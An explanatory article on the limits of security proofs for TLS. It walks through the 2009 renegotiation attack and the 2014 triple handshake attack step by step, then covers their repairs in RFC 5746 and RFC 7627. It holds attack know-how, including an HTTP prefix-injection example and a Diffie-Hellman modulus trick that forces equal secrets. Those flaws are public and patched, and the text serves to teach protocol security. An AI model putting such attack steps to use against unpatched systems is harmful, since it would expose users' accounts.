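# Cross-protocol, renegotiation and key-reuse attacks on security protocols that were verified in isolation

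## What does a security proof of a protocol promise?

A security protocol is a fixed exchange of messages that lets two computers on an untrusted network check each other's identity and agree on secret keys. The best known is Transport Layer Security (TLS), which protects web and mail traffic. Since the early 1980s, researchers have developed methods for proving mathematically that such protocols are secure. Each proof relies on assumptions about the protocol's environment, which is everything outside the protocol that can affect it: other protocols, other sessions, shared keys and the applications that use it. Researchers have broken several protocols whose proofs contained no error, because one of these assumptions did not hold in practice. Often these assumptions failed because of composition, which means running a protocol alongside others, or alongside further runs of itself, so that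 they share keys, state or data.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

In public-key encryption, each user has a public key and a mathematically related private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. To create a digital signature, the holder applies the private key to a message, and anyone can then use the public key to check that the holder signed exactly those bytes. The RSA scheme supports both encryption and signing, and a server may use one RSA key for both unless its certificate restricts the key.

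A browser uses a certificate to check whose public key it has received. A certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust, signs each certificate to state that a public key belongs to a given name, such as a web domain.

Diffie-Hellman key exchange lets two parties create a shared secret over a public channel. They agree on a prime p and a number g. One party picks a secret x and sends g^x mod p (the remainder when p divides g^x). The other picks a secret y and sends g^y mod p. Each raises the value it received to its own secret exponent, so both arrive at g^(xy) mod p. If p is large and well chosen, an eavesdropper who sees both transmitted values has no practical way to compute the shared secret. The exchange does not show either party who the other is, so protocols combine it with signatures.

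TLS also needs tools that work with shared secrets. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that only holders of a shared key can compute. A hash function condenses an input of any length into a short fingerprint. A pseudorandom function (PRF) takes a secret, a label and another input called the seed, and produces bytes that look random to anyone without the secret.

### The TLS 1.2 handshake

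Dierks and Rescorla (2008), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.2*, defined the version that, with its close predecessors, figures in most of the documented attacks. TLS 1.3 has since replaced it as the standard. A connection opens with a handshake, in which the parties authenticate, choose algorithms and agree on keys. The messages come in this order:

1. **ClientHello.** The client sends the highest version it supports, a 32-byte random value and a list of cipher suites, which are named combinations of algorithms.
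2. **ServerHello.** The server replies with the version and the one cipher suite it has chosen, its own 32-byte random value and an identifier for the session.
3. **Certificate.** The server sends its certificate, which contains its public key.
4. **ServerKeyExchange.** The server sends this message only for Diffie-Hellman with fresh values (the DHE suites). It holds p, g and g^x mod p, with a signature over those three values and the two random values.
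5. **CertificateRequest and ServerHelloDone.** The server may ask the client for a certificate, and then marks the end of its turn.
6. **Certificate and ClientKeyExchange.** The client sends a certificate if the server asked for one. It then sends its part of the key exchange: an encrypted secret for RSA, or g^y mod p for Diffie-Hellman.
7. **CertificateVerify.** A client with a signing certificate signs all the handshake messages so far.
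8. **ChangeCipherSpec and Finished.** The client announces that it is switching to the new keys and sends a check value under them. The server then does the same.

The key exchange produces a value called the premaster secret. With RSA, the client generates this secret as two bytes for the highest version it offered, followed by 46 random bytes, and encrypts it with the server's public key. The server signs nothing in this variant, and shows that it holds the private key only by decrypting the secret and computing a correct Finished message. With Diffie-Hellman, the premaster secret is g^(xy) mod p. The server's signature in step 4 authenticates its public Diffie-Hellman value but does not cover the choice of cipher suite.

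Both variants then continue in the same way, with "+" standing for concatenation:

```
master secret = PRF(premaster secret, "master secret",
                    client random + server random)      first 48 bytes

key block     = PRF(master secret, "key expansion",
                    server random + client random)      as long as needed

check value   = PRF(master secret, "client finished" or "server finished",
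                    Hash(handshake messages))           first 12 bytes
```

The two parties split the key block into a MAC key and an encryption key for each direction, plus starting values for some ciphers. One suite with 256-bit AES encryption uses 128 bytes of the key block. Because each output is derived with a different label, the bytes in a Finished message reveal nothing about the traffic keys. This is a small example of key separation, the rule that each key is used for one purpose in one protocol.

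The check value in the Finished message depends on the transcript, the ordered record of all handshake messages as one party saw them. If an attacker deletes the strong cipher suites from the ClientHello on its way to the server, the two transcripts differ, the check values do not match and the handshake fails. The transcript begins at the ClientHello of the current handshake, so it includes nothing sent earlier on the same connection. The master secret depends only on the premaster secret and the two random values, not on the certificates.

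In TLS, a connection is one live link, and a session is the set of agreed secrets and parameters that several connections may reuse. Resumption opens a new connection from an earlier session. The parties exchange new random values and derive new traffic keys from the old master secret, skipping the certificates and the key exchange. Renegotiation is a full new handshake inside an existing connection, protected by the current keys. For example, *Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters* (Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2014) explains that the Apache web server triggers renegotiation when a visitor first opens a protected directory and must present a certificate.

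### What a proof consists of

Designers long worked by trial and error. Someone proposed a protocol, others tried to break it, and if they failed for long enough, people assumed it was adequate. In *Entity Authentication and Key Distribution*, Bellare and Rogaway (1993) observed that this method had a poor record and that some protocols were broken years after publication. They instead adopted a method that requires defining the goal and proving that the protocol meets it if some well-studied mathematical problem is hard.

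A theorem about a protocol's security has four parts: a model of the protocol, a list of the actions open to the adversary, a security goal such as "no one else learns the key", and hardness assumptions, for example that nobody can forge signatures. The model always simplifies the standard and the software. The proof shows that, if the assumptions hold, an adversary limited to the listed actions cannot defeat the goal in the modelled protocol. An attack that uses an action missing from the list does not contradict the theorem.

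Such theorems come in two main styles, which differ most in how they treat the cryptography. In *SoK*, a survey of computer-aided cryptography, Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues class both as work on the security of a design, which is separate from whether the code is correct.

### The symbolic model

Dolev and Yao introduced the approach now known as the symbolic model in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983). They assume perfect cryptography, meaning that an encrypted message reveals nothing without the private key and nobody can tamper with the directory of public keys. They treat a message as a formal term to which users apply operations such as "encrypt for B", and ignore its bits. The attacker, whom they call a saboteur, can obtain, alter and replace any message on the network. He is also a legitimate user, so he can start conversations with others and they can start conversations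 with him.

In one of Dolev and Yao's examples, an attacker Z learns a secret without breaking any encryption. A encrypts the secret M for B and sends it with both names attached unencrypted. B normally confirms by sending M back encrypted for A. Z intercepts the first message and forwards the encrypted part to B under his own name. B follows the protocol and returns M encrypted for Z, who decrypts it. Putting the sender's name inside the encryption with M prevents this attack, because Z cannot change the name there. Dolev and Yao prove the repaired version secure, but they also show that adding another layer of encryption, which looks like extra protection, makes it breakable again.

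The proof assumes that Z can only apply his own operations and get other users to perform steps of the protocol under analysis on inputs of his choice. This leaves out responses that Z can get from other protocols. Suppose A uses the repaired version of the example, but B still answers messages in the old format and uses the same key for both. Z intercepts A's message, takes the encrypted part and sends it to B as an old-format message from Z. B decrypts it, encrypts the contents for Z and sends them back, and Z reads M. The theorem about the repaired version is still true, but it assumes that B runs only that version. This is a cross-protocol attack, which uses messages or responses from one protocol to break another. The old version was already insecure by itself, so a cautious B would have switched it off. Cases in which both protocols are secure on their own are harder to guard against.

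Because the symbolic model reduces cryptography to rules for rewriting terms, a computer can do much of the searching. One current tool is the Tamarin prover. Users give it a protocol, possible adversaries and the desired properties, and it returns either a proof or an example of an attack, according to the summary of *Modeling and Analyzing Security Protocols with Tamarin, A Comprehensive Guide* (2025). The symbolic model's drawback is that its terms differ from real bit strings, a gap Dax (2025) explores in *Advancing Security Protocol Verification*.

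### The computational model

Bellare and Rogaway dropped the assumption that cryptography is perfect. In their computational model, messages are strings of bits, the adversary is any efficient algorithm, and security means that its chance of success is negligible, falling faster than the inverse of any polynomial as keys grow longer. The adversary carries every message between the honest parties, so it can deliver, change, delay or replay messages as it likes. It can also start any number of runs between any parties.

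Successful authentication is hard to define against an adversary this strong. Bellare and Rogaway require that a party accept only if its intended partner took part in a matching conversation, in which the same messages passed in the same order. If a protocol is secure, the adversary has no better way to make a party accept than to relay messages faithfully, as a wire would.

Jager, Kohlar and colleagues, in *On the Security of TLS-DHE in the Standard Model*, applied an extended version of this game to a slightly simplified TLS handshake with Diffie-Hellman. The game has a number of parties, each with one long-term key pair, and each party runs many instances of the protocol. Cryptographers call these instances oracles, since they answer the adversary's questions with the help of a secret key. The adversary has four kinds of query:

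- *Send* delivers a message of the adversary's choice to an instance and returns the reply.
- *Reveal* returns the key that an instance has agreed.
- *Corrupt* returns a party's long-term private key.
- *Test*, which the adversary may use only once, returns either the real key of an instance or a random one, depending on a hidden coin flip.

The adversary wins if an instance accepts without having a matching conversation with exactly one instance at its uncorrupted partner. It also wins if it guesses the coin correctly noticeably more than half the time, without having used *Reveal* to get the key or corrupted one of the parties too early. The theorem bounds the probability of winning by adding up the chances of breaking the signature scheme, the Diffie-Hellman exchange and the PRF. The bound grows with the number of parties and runs per party.

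So the theorem covers only one kind of composition, because "many sessions" in such a game means many runs of the same protocol. In Bellare and Rogaway's formal definition, the protocol under analysis is a function that determines every reply an instance gives. The procedure that hands out long-term keys is also part of that protocol. *Send* makes a party use its private key in the ways the protocol prescribes. *Corrupt* reveals the whole key, and from then on the theorem guarantees little about new runs with that party. The game has no query for the case in between, where a server also uses the key in some older protocol and so performs certain private-key operations for the attacker while keeping the key secret.

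### Three ways to miss an assumption

Some papers explicitly exclude cases from their proofs. Jager and colleagues state that they do not consider the abbreviated handshake used for resumption, attacks through side channels such as error messages, or cross-protocol attacks. As they point out, a server can always insist on a full handshake, but few operators would want to. Bhargavan and colleagues report that all major browsers and web servers support resumption by default because it saves time and computation. The proof also assumes that client and server both have certificates, which Jager and colleagues acknowledge is rare in practice. A careful reader can find all of these limits, but someone who has only heard that TLS "has been proved secure" won't know about them.

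In other cases the model cannot express the danger, and the paper may not warn readers about it. In the game of Jager and colleagues, each instance executes one run and holds one agreed key, so the game cannot represent renegotiation, where a second handshake takes place inside the same connection. The symbolic model also leaves out some attacks. Daniel Bleichenbacher found that an attacker can exploit a TLS server that reveals whether a decrypted RSA message has the correct padding, the filler bytes around the secret. Dierks and Rescorla therefore require the server to continue with a random premaster secret when the padding is wrong. Dolev and Yao's model cannot represent this attack because its terms have no padding. Bellare and Rogaway criticized an earlier, logic-based method because its proofs ruled out only the flaws that the logic could capture, so "a positive result gives no assurance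 that everything is all right". The same caution applies to a game that includes only one protocol.

Finally, the theorem and the model may both be adequate, but the user may apply the result outside its scope. The secure channel that Jager and colleagues define delivers exactly the messages that the sender sent, except that an attacker can always cut off the end. A receiver can detect this in TLS by checking for a closing message, *close_notify*. Bhargavan and colleagues found that many web applications ignored its absence, and used this to attack logins without violating what TLS guarantees. When a user logs in, the server sends the browser a cookie, a small token that identifies the user from then on, followed by the word "secure", which means that the browser must never send the cookie unencrypted. The attacker chose the length of a web address earlier in the same response so that the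 first encrypted fragment ended just before that word, and then closed the connection. Chrome, Opera and Safari accepted the incomplete response and stored the cookie without the restriction, so the attacker could collect it from an unencrypted request. The attack worked against Google Accounts, but browser makers have since mostly fixed this form of it.

Who should have prevented this is open to argument. Dierks and Rescorla warn that anyone who designs a protocol to run over TLS must know which security properties TLS lacks, and cannot safely rely on those properties. On that view, the browser makers were at fault. But TLS was also meant to be a drop-in replacement for ordinary network functions that programmers could use without understanding the cryptography. Bhargavan and colleagues list several common but false beliefs about TLS, including that the party at the other end of a connection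 cannot change. They do not decide whether the protocol or its users are to blame, but argue that researchers should analyse TLS and the applications above it together.

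## How did the 2009 renegotiation attack work?

In August 2009, Marsh Ray of the authentication company PhoneFactor found that an attacker could insert data at the start of another person's TLS connection without breaking any cryptography. The attack exploits renegotiation, a new handshake that either party can start inside an existing connection. Ray and a colleague, Steve Dispensa, described the attack to a large group of vendors under a non-disclosure agreement on 29 September. According to The Register's *Tech titans meet in secret to plug SSL hole* (2009), the vendors planned to work on a fix in secret until the end of the year.

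The weakness stayed secret for five weeks. In early November, Martin Rex of the software company SAP also noticed it during a mailing-list discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the TLS standard, and posted about it there. Ray and Dispensa then published their findings. Weimer (2009), in *CVE-2009-3555 for TLS renegotiation MITM attacks*, asked whether Rex should get the credit, since he had gone public first. Rex (2009), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Secure Renegotiation*, named Ray as the first discoverer.

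### Why web servers renegotiated

SSL 3.0, the direct predecessor of TLS, introduced renegotiation in 1996. Ray and Dispensa's *History of the TLS Authentication Gap Bug* lists three purposes for it: refreshing the keys, switching to another cipher, and asking for a client certificate partway through a connection. Servers mostly used it to ask for certificates.

Web servers needed renegotiation because a browser requests a page only after the handshake, inside the encrypted connection. A site may have both a public landing page and a directory that only certificate holders may open. Requiring a certificate from everyone during the handshake would shut the public out, so servers such as Apache and Microsoft's IIS read the request first and renegotiated only if the page was protected.

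By then the server already held a request from a client it had not identified. HTTP had no response code for asking a browser to resend its request over the newly authenticated connection, so the server applied the new identity to the old request. Ray and Dispensa (2009), in *Renegotiating TLS*, call this an "authentication gap". The encryption continues without a break, but nothing proves that the client is the same before and after the renegotiation.

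### The attack step by step

Suppose that Alice's browser connects to a pizza shop's server, and that an attacker controls some point on the network between them.

1. Alice's browser sends its ClientHello. The attacker holds it back.
2. The attacker opens a connection to the server and completes an ordinary handshake. The attacker and the server now share keys.
3. Over this connection the attacker sends a prefix, which is usually the beginning of a web request.
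4. The attacker forwards Alice's ClientHello to the server through the same encrypted connection. The server receives a ClientHello inside an existing connection and treats it as the start of a renegotiation.
5. The attacker relays the rest of the handshake unchanged, decrypting the server's messages for Alice and encrypting Alice's messages for the server.
6. Alice and the server switch to their new keys, which the attacker does not have. From here on the attacker can only pass encrypted data along, and the server adds Alice's data to the end of the prefix.

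The Finished messages do not expose the attack. Their check values depend on the transcript, which starts at the ClientHello of the current handshake. Alice is running her first handshake and the server its second, but both have recorded the same messages, so the values match. Alice's browser also receives the shop's genuine certificate, so it shows no warning.

Giesen, Kohlar and Stebila (2013), in *On the Security of TLS Renegotiation*, illustrate the result with a pizza order. A web request begins with a line that names the page, followed by header lines that each consist of a name, a colon and a value. Servers skip headers whose names they do not recognise. In a slightly adapted version of the example, the attacker's prefix is

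```
GET /pizza?deliver-to=attacker HTTP/1.1
X-Ignore-This: 
```

with no line break after the colon. Alice's browser then sends her own order, together with her login cookie:

```
GET /pizza?deliver-to=alice HTTP/1.1
Cookie: account=alice
```

The server joins the two pieces and reads a single request:

```
GET /pizza?deliver-to=attacker HTTP/1.1
X-Ignore-This: GET /pizza?deliver-to=alice HTTP/1.1
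Cookie: account=alice
```

The server reads Alice's request line as the value of a meaningless header and ignores it. Her cookie is on a separate line, so the server still applies it to the attacker's request. The shop delivers the pizza to the attacker and charges Alice.

This version needs no client certificate, as long as the server accepts a renegotiation started by the client side. Ray and Dispensa found that a then-current Apache server did. If the site uses client certificates, the attacker can instead send a complete request for a protected page and wait for the server to demand a renegotiation. Alice's browser supplies her certificate and signs the new handshake, and the server then carries out the attacker's request in her name.

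The attacker must first get onto the network path, for example through a flaw in a home router. After that, the attacker may not need to wait for Alice to visit the shop. Ray and Dispensa suggested altering any unencrypted page she loads so that it contains an invisible image from the target site. Her browser would then open the connection by itself, and with common settings it might send a certificate without asking her.

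### What the attacker can learn

The attacker does not break any keys or decrypt any of Alice's traffic. Rex notes that the attacker cannot read the server's reply to the injected request, since the server encrypts it for Alice. That limits the attack to requests that do damage when the server carries them out, such as an order or a password reset. At first, many people compared the attack to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send an unwanted request to another site.

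The attacker could not decrypt the victim's request but could make some servers reveal its contents. Rescorla (2009) raised this possibility in *TLS renegotiation issue*, the notice of the attack sent to the TLS working group. About a week later, Anil Kurmus demonstrated it on Twitter, as Ristic (2009) describes in *Not just CSRF*. Kurmus's prefix was a request to post a status update from the attacker's own account. It ended where the text of the update belonged, so Twitter treated the victim's request as that text. The victim's request included a header with the victim's user name and password, which Twitter would then publish on the attacker's page. Twitter stopped the attack by switching off renegotiation, but the same method threatened any site that let users publish text.

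Early on, Moxie Marlinspike, a researcher who had found several previous weaknesses in SSL, told The Register that the attack was clever but that, as far as he knew, it did not affect common uses such as webmail and online banking, largely because it appeared to target client certificates. Kurmus's Twitter demonstration did not need client certificates, only a header containing the password and a place to publish it.

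Mail servers were also exposed. *Redirecting and modifying SMTP mail with TLS session renegotiation attacks* (Venema, 2009) describes a prefix that opens a new message with addresses the attacker chooses and stops where the text should begin. The server then treats everything the victim sends, including commands, as the text of that message. This works only if the server reads the victim's ClientHello before it answers the attacker's commands, because the victim's mail program needs to receive those answers under the new keys. Venema's own mail server, Postfix, read one encrypted record at a time when it ran with the OpenSSL library, so it answered too early and the attack failed, although nobody had designed this behaviour as a defence.

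### A flaw in TLS or in the applications?

Engineers immediately disagreed about where the fault lay. Adam Langley's blog post *The TLS flaw that wasn't* (ImperialViolet, 2009) blamed the web servers. Langley argued that TLS had exactly the properties its designers intended, but that the servers' programmers had misunderstood what it provided and had run a request from before authentication as if it came from the authenticated client. Giesen and colleagues similarly write that this is "not strictly speaking an attack on TLS", but on the way some applications process the data.

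Rex called it a "protocol design flaw". He pointed out that the standard required renegotiation to be mostly invisible in the application's data, and that applications assumed an authentication applied to everything they received through the channel. Laurie (2009), in *Another Protocol Bites The Dust*, described a serious problem in SSL that web servers had made worse through "incredibly bad design".

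Langley's case is strongest for client certificates, where the server asks for the renegotiation and can tell which request came first. He described that configuration as extremely uncommon. The pizza attack does not depend on it, and in that attack the application may be unable to detect the renegotiation, because many TLS libraries give the application one continuous stream of bytes without marking where a renegotiation took place.

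Ray and Dispensa's slides show a short client program that connects to a server, checks that the certificate carries the right name and then exchanges data. The program was secure under SSL 2.0, but the same code became vulnerable under SSL 3.0 if the library handled renegotiation silently. They also say that the designers of renegotiation expected identities to accumulate, so that an anonymous client could later prove who it was and remain the same client. If so, TLS did not have the properties its designers intended. Programmers would have found little about this in the SSL 3.0 specification, which mentions renegotiation only twice.

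The repair depended more on who could act than on who was to blame. Alice's browser took part in what looked like one normal handshake, so even a client that had never implemented renegotiation could be attacked, and its programmers could not detect this. Langley accepted that the fix would go into TLS.

### How RFC 5746 repaired it

The quickest remedy was to forbid renegotiation. Laurie published an OpenSSL patch that did so, and told operators to redesign any site that needed renegotiation. Ray and Dispensa estimate that a ban would have suited at least 95% of sites. The rest included business-to-business web services and smart-card systems, some with millions of cards. The first patches also broke the anonymity network Tor, which relied on renegotiation but had not been vulnerable.

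A lasting repair had to bind each renegotiation to the connection in which it took place. One idea was to derive the new keys partly from the old ones, but existing cryptographic hardware did not support this. Rex proposed that both sides add the check values of the previous handshake to the new transcript without sending them, so no new message field was needed. But this changed the cryptographic calculations, and Ray and Dispensa say that some sites could not have deployed it for years.

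The IETF chose to send the values openly. Rescorla, Ray and colleagues (2010), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Renegotiation Indication Extension*, published as RFC 5746, define a field called *renegotiation_info* for the two hello messages. Each party stores the check values from the last pair of Finished messages on the connection, which the standard calls *verify_data*. The field then works as follows:

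| Handshake | In the ClientHello | In the ServerHello |
|---|---|---|
| First on the connection | Empty | Empty |
| Renegotiation | Client's previous value (12 bytes) | Client's and server's previous values (24 bytes) |

Each side compares what it receives with what it has stored and ends the handshake if they differ.

Some old servers rejected any ClientHello that contained an extension, although the standard required them to ignore unknown extensions. To connect to these servers, a client may omit the *renegotiation_info* extension from its first handshake and instead add the signalling value 0x00FF to its list of cipher suites. This value does not represent any real algorithms, and servers cannot select it. Old servers ignore it as an unknown suite, while updated servers treat it as an empty *renegotiation_info* extension.

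If Alice and the server are both updated, the pizza attack fails at step 4. Alice is starting her first handshake, so her ClientHello carries an empty field or the signalling value. The server has already completed a handshake on this connection, so it requires the 12 bytes from the attacker's Finished message and aborts when they are missing. The attacker sent those bytes and could write them into Alice's ClientHello, but then Alice and the server would have different transcripts, and their new Finished messages would not match. Alice's browser would also reject the server's reply, which would contain 24 bytes in a field that should be empty.

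The repair still allows either party to present a different certificate in a renegotiation, and an application that checked the certificate only once may miss the change. The field also identifies the earlier handshake by its check values alone, and in 2014 Bhargavan and colleagues showed how an attacker could make these values equal on two separate connections.

### Deployment and TLS 1.3

Servers could protect their users without waiting for browser updates by refusing to renegotiate with unpatched clients. Browsers had a harder choice because, when a server did not send the new field, they could not distinguish a vulnerable server from one that never renegotiated. Refusing to connect to any server without the field would have cut users off from many harmless sites, but connecting anyway left them exposed on the vulnerable ones. Rescorla and colleagues concede that no client behaviour could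 guarantee both security and full compatibility during the transition.

By July 2013, more than three years after the repair appeared, 82% of TLS websites supported it, according to a survey cited by Giesen and colleagues. Another 9% did not renegotiate at all, and the remaining 9% still allowed insecure renegotiation. Clients have since become stricter. OpenSSL 3.0, released in 2021, refuses by default to connect to a server that does not support RFC 5746.

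The IETF dropped renegotiation from TLS 1.3, published in 2018. A short message now refreshes the keys, and a server can request a client certificate later in a connection without a new handshake. The client's signature then covers the transcript of the connection's original handshake, so an attacker cannot transfer the signature to another connection. Servers that still accept TLS 1.2 depend on RFC 5746 unless they refuse to renegotiate.

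## Why did the repaired protocol fail again in 2014?

RFC 5746 ties each renegotiation to the previous handshake by repeating that handshake's check values. This works only if no two connections have the same check values. In Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the Week*, the cryptographer Matthew Green splits this into two assumptions, that no two handshakes produce the same master secret and that no two consist of the same messages. Green writes that this had seemed "a pretty safe thing to assume".

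In March 2014, Bhargavan and colleagues published the triple handshake attack, which makes both assumptions false. The attack came out of an attempt to prove a TLS implementation secure, as Bhargavan told the TLS working group in *MITM Attacks on Client Authentication after Resumption* (2014).

### What the attacker needs

In the triple handshake attack, the attacker runs a server that Alice knowingly connects to, rather than sitting on the network between her and an honest server as in the pizza attack. Suppose Alice logs in to her bank with a client certificate and is willing to use the same certificate to log in to the attacker's site. The attacker wants the bank to carry out a request in Alice's name.

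Reusing a certificate this way is more reasonable than reusing a password. Trusted authorities often issue certificates as general proof of identity, and Alice never reveals her private key when she uses one. Her signature also covers the handshake messages, including the server's certificate, so the bank should reject a signature made for the attacker's site.

The attack also requires Alice's browser and the bank to support resumption. The bank must request certificates through renegotiation and treat data from before and after it as coming from one client. Alice's browser must accept a different server certificate during renegotiation. Bhargavan and colleagues tested browsers, web libraries, mail programs and virtual private network (VPN) software, and found that the vast majority silently accepted the change.

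According to Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2014) in *Strengthening Master Secrets!*, Martin Rex described a simpler attack of this kind in 2009. In that attack, a client connects to a malicious server and then renegotiates with a certificate, and the malicious server forwards the renegotiation to the target. RFC 5746 stopped this because the check values that the client and the target kept from their earlier handshakes didn't match. The triple handshake attack gets past this check by making the values equal.

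### First handshake: two connections get the same master secret

The attacker's server begins by running two handshakes side by side, one with Alice and one with the bank. With RSA key exchange, it proceeds as follows:

1. Alice's browser sends a ClientHello to the attacker, who forwards it to the bank. If the browser also offers other kinds of key exchange, the attacker removes them from the list.
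2. The bank answers with a ServerHello, which the attacker forwards to Alice. Both connections now have the same two random values and the same session identifier.
3. The bank sends its certificate. The attacker sends Alice the certificate of the attacker's own site instead.
4. Alice's browser creates a premaster secret and encrypts it with the attacker's public key. The attacker decrypts it, encrypts it again with the bank's public key and sends it on.
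5. The attacker computes a correct Finished message for each connection.

The master secret depends only on the premaster secret and the two random values. These are the same on both connections, so the master secrets and traffic keys are too. The Finished messages don't expose the attacker's changes, because the attacker is a party to both handshakes and computes each check value from the messages exchanged on that connection.

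The check values on the two connections still differ, because Alice received the attacker's certificate and the bank sent its own. If the attacker moved straight to renegotiation, RFC 5746 would stop the attack.

### The Diffie-Hellman version

If Alice's browser or the bank refuses RSA key exchange, the attacker can use Diffie-Hellman instead. Normally, an attacker in the middle of two Diffie-Hellman exchanges ends up with a different secret in each. But TLS 1.2 lets the server choose the modulus p, and the attacker uses this to make the two secrets match.

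Let P be the bank's public value, g^x mod p. The bank sends p, g and P. The attacker replaces p with

```
p' = P(P − 1)
```

and signs the altered parameters with the private key of the attacker's own site. The new modulus is not prime, and every positive power of P is equal to P modulo p'. This is because P² = P(P − 1) + P, so dividing P² by P(P − 1) leaves the remainder P. Multiplying by P again gives the same remainder each time. Whatever secret exponent y Alice's browser picks, it therefore computes P^y mod p' = P.

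The attacker discards Alice's public value and sends the bank g instead. The bank raises g to its secret exponent x and also gets P. Alice and the bank now have the same premaster secret, P, which the attacker read in the bank's message.

Small numbers show how this works. Suppose that the bank uses p = 23, g = 5 and the secret exponent 6, and that Alice's browser picks the secret exponent 3:

```
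Bank's public value:      P  = 5^6 mod 23 = 8
Attacker's modulus:       p' = 8 × 7 = 56
Alice sends:              5^3 mod 56 = 13     (the attacker discards it)
Alice's premaster secret: 8^3 mod 56 = 512 − 9 × 56 = 8
Attacker sends the bank:  5
Bank's premaster secret:  5^6 mod 23 = 8
```

Alice's browser could prevent this by checking that the modulus is prime. Bhargavan and colleagues report that no mainstream TLS implementation did a full check, because programmers considered it too slow. A modulus of the form P(P − 1) is always even, which can cause errors in some software, but odd numbers that work just as well are easy to find.

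Even a client that accepted only well-known primes could be vulnerable. An attacker can send −1 (that is, p − 1) as a public value. Every power of −1 is 1 or −1, so the premaster secret has only two possible values, and the attacker has a good chance of getting the same one on both connections. All web browsers accepted −1. Among the 10,000 most popular websites, so did about 12% of the servers that supported this kind of key exchange. Diffie-Hellman over elliptic curves has the same weakness in principle if the server can define its own curve, but the implementations the team tested supported only standard curves.

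### Why the shared secret seemed harmless

After the first handshake, Alice and the bank have the same master secret, but each believes that only the attacker shares it. Cryptographers call this an unknown key-share attack, in which two honest parties share a key but at least one is mistaken about whom it shares it with.

By itself, this gives the attacker almost nothing. Alice knows that she is connected to the attacker's site, and the bank has no reason to think it is talking to Alice. The attacker could already read and change everything on both connections, and could relay messages between them by decrypting and re-encrypting them. Bhargavan and colleagues write that the RSA case would not surprise a cryptographer, since only the client contributes to the premaster secret. But protocol specifications rarely mentioned it, and it kept surprising people who designed protocols on top of TLS.

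The shared secret became dangerous because other features, including resumption, relied on each session having its own. Resumption accepts knowledge of the master secret as proof that the other party took part in the original session, and never checks the certificates again.

### Second handshake: resumption makes the check values equal

When Alice's browser opens a new connection to the attacker's site and asks to resume the earlier session, the attacker opens a new connection to the bank. This time the attacker forwards every handshake message unchanged in both directions.

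The shortened handshake contains no certificates and no key exchange, so its messages are the same on both connections. Alice's browser and the bank therefore record identical transcripts, and because they also have the same master secret, they compute identical check values. The only remaining difference is in their stored session data, since Alice's browser has the attacker's certificate on record, while the bank used its own.

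The attacker still knows the master secret, can derive the new traffic keys, and uses them to send the bank a request that needs a client certificate.

### Third handshake: the bank accepts Alice's login

The bank responds by asking for a renegotiation, and the attacker again forwards everything unchanged. Alice's browser puts its last check value into the *renegotiation_info* field, as RFC 5746 requires. The bank compares this value with its own record, and they match. The bank's reply passes the browser's check in the same way.

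The bank then sends its real certificate and asks for Alice's. Her browser sends it and signs the transcript. The signature is valid and covers exactly the messages the bank saw, so the bank accepts it. Alice and the bank now share new keys that the attacker doesn't know, but the bank attributes the attacker's earlier request to Alice.

| After the | Master secret at Alice and the bank | Check values at Alice and the bank | Does the attacker know the keys? |
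|---|---|---|---|
| First handshake | Same | Different | Yes |
| Resumption | Same | Same | Yes |
| Renegotiation | Same, newly agreed | Same | No |

This gives the attacker more power than the 2009 attack did, because the attacker can also send data to Alice's browser before the renegotiation, such as a page containing a script. Under the same-origin policy, browsers normally let a script read only pages from its own site. But Alice's browser still associates the connection with the attacker's site, so the script can read pages that the bank sends over it. Bhargavan and colleagues built a web server that carried out the attack. They note that websites' usual protections against forged requests do not help, because the browser treats the bank's pages as coming from the attacker's site.

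### How serious was it?

In ImperialViolet's *TLS Triple Handshakes* (2014), published on the day of the disclosure, Adam Langley of Google told readers not to panic. He pointed out that the attack affected only sites that requested client certificates through renegotiation and protocols that relied on TLS to identify a connection. The vast majority of users had never used a client certificate. Bhargavan and colleagues agree that such servers were not widespread, but say that banks, certificate authorities and VPN services still ran them.

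Green considered the triple handshake attack far less dangerous in practice than Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL library that became public in April 2014, but more fundamental. Programmers could fix Heartbleed by correcting one library, whereas the triple handshake flaw was in TLS itself and affected every library that followed the standard.

Browser makers could protect their users without waiting for servers to change, by making the browser reject a different server certificate during renegotiation. The makers of Chrome and Internet Explorer did this, and Apple fixed Safari in a later update. Microsoft and the developers of NSS, the TLS library in Firefox, also began to reject Diffie-Hellman values such as −1. Langley's post included an image from a server that renegotiated with an unrelated certificate, so readers could tell that their browser was safe if the image was broken.

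This fix stops the attack only at the third handshake. The attacker can still give two connections the same master secret and, after resumption, the same check values. That was enough to defeat other systems, including some wireless network logins and *tls-unique*, an identifier that applications used to tell connections apart. Langley described the underlying fault as a TLS handshake that "hashes in too little information, and always has".

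### The extended master secret

Bhargavan and colleagues proposed two ways to repair TLS. One would extend the approach of RFC 5746 to resumption, with both sides repeating a fingerprint of the original session in their hello messages. The other would change how TLS computes the master secret, so that different sessions could never share one.

The IETF standardised the second proposal in September 2015. Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2015), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Session Hash and Extended Master Secret Extension*, published as RFC 7627, replace the two random values in the old formula with a hash of the transcript. Langley and Marsh Ray are among the co-authors. The new formula is:

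```
session hash  = Hash(all handshake messages from ClientHello
                     up to and including ClientKeyExchange)

master secret = PRF(premaster secret, "extended master secret",
                    session hash)                  first 48 bytes
```

The session hash covers the random values, the cipher suite, the key exchange messages and any certificates. It stops at the ClientKeyExchange because both sides can then compute the master secret and immediately erase the premaster secret from memory. The remote-login protocol SSH already mixed a hash of its key exchange messages into its keys.

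If Alice's browser and the bank both use the new formula, the attacker can still give them the same premaster secret. But their transcripts differ because Alice's contains the attacker's certificate and the bank's contains its own. With Diffie-Hellman, the moduli also differ (56 for Alice and 23 for the bank in the example above). The different transcripts produce different session hashes, and therefore different master secrets. The attacker can still complete both handshakes, but the two sessions are unrelated.

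The attack then fails at the second handshake. If the attacker forwards the resumption messages unchanged, the bank computes its Finished message with one master secret and Alice's browser checks it with another, so the browser ends the connection. The attacker could resume each session separately and compute a suitable Finished message for each side, but the check values would differ and RFC 5746 would stop the renegotiation.

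The attacker could avoid the new formula by claiming not to support it. The attacker is a party to both original handshakes, so Alice's browser and the bank would each think they were dealing with old software. If both agreed to continue, they would use the old formula and get the same master secret again.

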